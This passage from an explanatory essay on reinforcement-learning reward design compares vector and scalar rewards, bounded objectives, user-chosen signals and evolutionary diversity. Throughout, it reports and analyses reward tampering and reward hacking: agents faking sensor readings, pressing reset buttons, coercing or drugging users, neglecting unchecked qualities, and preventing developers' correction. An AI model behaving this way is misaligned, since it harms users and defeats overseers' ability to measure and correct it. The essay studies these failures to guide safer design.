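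Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals with many separate drives. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours, and the value it puts on food changes with how hungry it is. This is evidence of how evolved brains work, but it doesn't show that a scalar reward couldn't produce similar behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did, but they think it is more practical to build them in.

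A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues made the more basic objection that if a rule S turns the vector V into a number, the agent is still maximising a single objective, S(V), with a complicated formula. This is true for the robot's four plans, because whatever rule ranks them, the designers could number them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and tell the robot to maximise that number. The same method works for any consistent ranking of finitely many outcomes.

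Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single number cannot represent every rule for ranking outcomes. For example, it cannot represent a rule that puts the slightest gain in safety above any amount of tidiness if scores can vary continuously. But a computer stores only finitely many values, so this exception matters little in practice.

Even if each whole outcome can be scored with a single number, fixed rewards for each step may not reproduce the same ranking. Suppose a robot works for two steps. At each step it can dust, which adds 1 to its first objective, or polish, which adds 1 to its second. Its owner scores the result by the lower of the two totals, so doing one of each is worth 1 and doing the same thing twice is worth 0. Let dusting earn a fixed reward x and polishing a fixed reward y. The robot prefers dusting then polishing over dusting twice only if y is greater than x. It prefers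 polishing then dusting over polishing twice only if x is greater than y. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, with or without discounting.

The problem disappears if the reward can depend on what the robot has already done, since the second step can then earn a point only for the task it has not yet done. A scalar reward can therefore express the owner's wishes if the robot's state includes a running total for each objective. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, but ask why designers would give an agent those totals and then make it learn from one number. With a threshold, designers may also have to withhold the reward until the end of the task, because a score can pass the threshold and later fall below it. Such infrequent rewards slow learning.

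So the claim that one utility is enough holds up well in principle, and the case for vectors is mainly practical.

### What the vector still offers

The same commenter said that separate scores let people inspect each score and change the rule for combining them while the agent is running, neither of which is possible with a single number, however complicated its formula. A robot that has learned the tidiness and safety of each plan can switch from the hasty plan to the steady one as soon as its owner lowers the weight of tidiness. A robot that has learned only the sums can't do this, because a total of 11 for the hasty plan could mean 10 for tidiness and 1 for safety or the reverse.

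Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn the best policy for every possible rule, so that a person can choose among those policies. They consider this important because people's values change, sometimes quickly. Separate scores also let an agent explain its choices better than a single reward does. The agent could report that it went left because this halved the risk of hitting someone, although it took a few seconds longer, rather than only that left scored higher.

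An agent may also notice when it doesn't know which trade-off people want. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person or shut down safely. If the bird flew straight into the machinery, the system could act at once and report its choice for review.

These benefits require more computation, and the amount grows as designers add objectives. The methods are also less developed than those for a single objective. Vamplew and colleagues estimated that, in early 2022, less than 1 per cent of reinforcement learning research dealt with several objectives.

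None of these rules stops an agent from tampering with its reward channel, and a cautious rule can even make it clear which score to change. Under all the rules except the sum, the reckless plan loses only because of its safety score. If the robot can change that reading from −3 to 5, the plan wins under every rule. Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry that conflicting objectives may each give the agent a reason to alter or switch off the others, and they consider the problem unresolved.

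### Objectives that can be satisfied

A homeostatic objective has a target, and the agent's score drops if it overshoots or falls short. For example, a heating system's score could be −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature in degrees. The score is 0 at 20 degrees and −4 at both 18 and 22. A system that maximised warmth would never have a reason to turn the heating down.

Roland Pihlakas, who co-wrote the essay with Smith, has worked on such objectives with several colleagues. Metoyer cites Pihlakas and Pyykkö's argument that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Squaring each need also favours balance. If an agent minimises the sum of its squared needs, lowering a need from 0.9 to 0.8 improves its score by 0.17, while lowering one from 0.2 to 0.1 improves it by only 0.03. The agent therefore gains most by attending to its most neglected need.

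An agent whose objective is capped at a target can still use extra resources to raise the probability of reaching that target, so Cohen's argument about competition for resources can apply to bounded objectives too.

In Metoyer's experiments, giving agents three bounded needs did not prevent tampering, because one press of the reset button satisfied all three. Nearly all the agents with the button failed to learn their task.

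The best policy would still have finished the task, so that failure doesn't show that bounding the reward is useless. The experiments also didn't test vector rewards, because the program combined the needs into one number and added the task reward before the agent learned from it. Testing separate objectives would require a separate channel for each, so that an agent that faked one reading would still have to deal with the others.

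Some of Metoyer's agents failed to balance their needs even when there was no button. When the needs grew by 0.05 per step, nine agents learned to pick up the key repeatedly, which relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Their average return, with later rewards discounted, was about −0.94. Metoyer found a route to the goal worth at least 0.97 in each of 200 layouts. The squared penalty punished neglect heavily, as intended, but these agents didn't learn to avoid the penalty.

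### Signals chosen by the user

In the book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose building rewards from many "grounded signals", which are measurements of the world such as costs, exam results, energy use and health data. A neural network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response. In a podcast, Silver suggested that such a system could avoid the paperclip disaster because it would detect people's distress and choose a different combination.

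Steven Byrnes disputes this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a powerful agent could raise the fitness reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drugging the user to sleep, or threatening the user into exercising. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could force the user to report satisfaction. Byrnes then imagines the network choosing weights for 100 signals, and argues that a clever way of choosing them is no help if every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible.

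Using several signals gives some protection against false readings. Putting a step counter in a paint shaker adds steps without changing the user's heart rate, so the trick would fail if the reward required both to change, unless the same device reported both. But forcing the user to exercise raises both the heart rate and the number of steps. The readings would be accurate and would agree, but the reward would still be wrong because it leaves out the user's freedom.

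Byrnes's argument is about future agents that plan far ahead and learn mostly from reward. He doesn't think it applies in the same way to current language models, which get much of their behaviour from human text. He also expects the usual remedy, in which developers notice bad behaviour, change the reward and train again, to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could foresee and prevent the correction. Byrnes's claim that every combination is dangerous is an informed judgement rather than a proof, but Silver and Sutton only sketch their proposal and don't specify a reward that would avoid the danger.

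### Qualities that nobody checks

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* contains a formal argument about what happens to qualities that a reward leaves out. It assumes that:

- good work has several qualities, and the evaluator checks only some of them
- the agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among them
- more effort on a quality improves it, but by less each time
- the agent responds to what the evaluator rewards

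The proof needs one more assumption, about how the agent behaves. It acts as if it gave each quality the following weight:

Checked quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

Unchecked quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's real importance, r is the weight the evaluator gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. At λ = 0, the agent would act only on real importance.

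By the theorem, the agent never puts more effort into an unchecked quality than it ideally should, and usually puts in less. This is because evaluation adds weight only to the checked qualities, and total effort is fixed. Economists have known a version of this since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

Suppose a summary should be accurate, clear and fair, all equally important, so that w = 1 for each. Let r = 1 for whatever the evaluator checks, let λ = 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then divides 100 units of effort in proportion to the squares of the weights:

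| Qualities checked | Effort on each checked quality | Effort on each unchecked quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Accuracy and clarity | 44.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| All three | 33.3 | – | 17.3 |

Checking clarity as well as accuracy improves the summary overall, but it cuts the effort spent on fairness from 16.7 to 11.1. Designers who add an objective may therefore make the agent worse at whatever they still don't measure.

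A second result is that the number of qualities to evaluate in a tool-using agent grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because each tool can be used well or badly, and so can many pairs of tools. If half of all pairs matter, 10 tools involve at least 33 qualities and 100 tools at least 2,575. Designers who can check five qualities per tool would cover all of them with 10 tools but at most 19 per cent with 100. This share falls towards zero as tools are added, unless the number of qualities designers can check also grows with the square of the number of tools.

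The paper's conclusion that distortion must keep getting worse doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which the first theorem doesn't establish. In the summary example, checking one quality out of three lowers total quality by 5.7 per cent. Under the same assumptions, checking one out of 100 lowers it by only 0.5 per cent. With so little checked, the evaluator draws very little effort away from the unchecked qualities, and the agent's own concern for the task determines most of what it does.

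Both results concern ordinary reward hacking, because the evaluator stays fixed. The paper also conjectures that agents above some level of ability would start putting effort into weakening the evaluator, which is closer to wireheading.

### Diversity among the agents

Designers can also keep a single reward and seek diverse behaviour from the agents. In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) tried this with evolutionary algorithms, which maintain a population of agents, make altered copies of them and select which survive. If the population contains many ways of behaving, some agents may do the task without tampering, even when tampering would earn more reward.

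Nilsen used two of the safety gridworlds, and in both of them the reward favoured tampering:

| Grid | Highest reward with tampering | Highest score for the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks and diamonds | 300 | 93 |
| Tomato watering | 54 | about 15 |

Four algorithms each had ten runs per grid, with a million trials per run. One of them, NEAT, selected agents for their reward while protecting variety in their neural networks. It never kept an agent that did either task as intended. Different networks can behave the same way, and the best agents all ended up tampering.

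Novelty search ignored reward and selected agents that behaved differently from the others. Two quality-diversity algorithms made agents compete for reward only against agents that behaved similarly. In rocks and diamonds, Nilsen described behaviour by where the diamond and the three rocks ended up, so an agent that delivered only the diamond didn't compete with one that had changed the rules and delivered everything. All three methods found the intended solution in all ten runs.

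The tomato grid was harder, because an agent could tamper just by walking to the bucket and staying there, while watering the plants took skill. Only the quality-diversity methods produced agents that watered nearly as well as a person would, but not reliably. These methods also depended on a description of behaviour that counted the plants the agent had watered. When Nilsen replaced it with a plain list of the agent's moves, one of the two methods ended with a population in which every agent tampered and they differed only in the routes they took to the bucket.

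Even when a population includes honest agents, developers still have to identify them, and they can't use the reward to do so because agents that tamper with it score higher. The researchers demonstrated one selection method on populations from the more successful quality-diversity runs. They started with the agent that had the highest reward and worked down, discarding every agent that cheated, until they reached a safe one. They detected cheating by comparing each agent's reward with the grid's hidden score. Outside a simulation there is no hidden score, so developers would need an independent evaluator to make the same selection.
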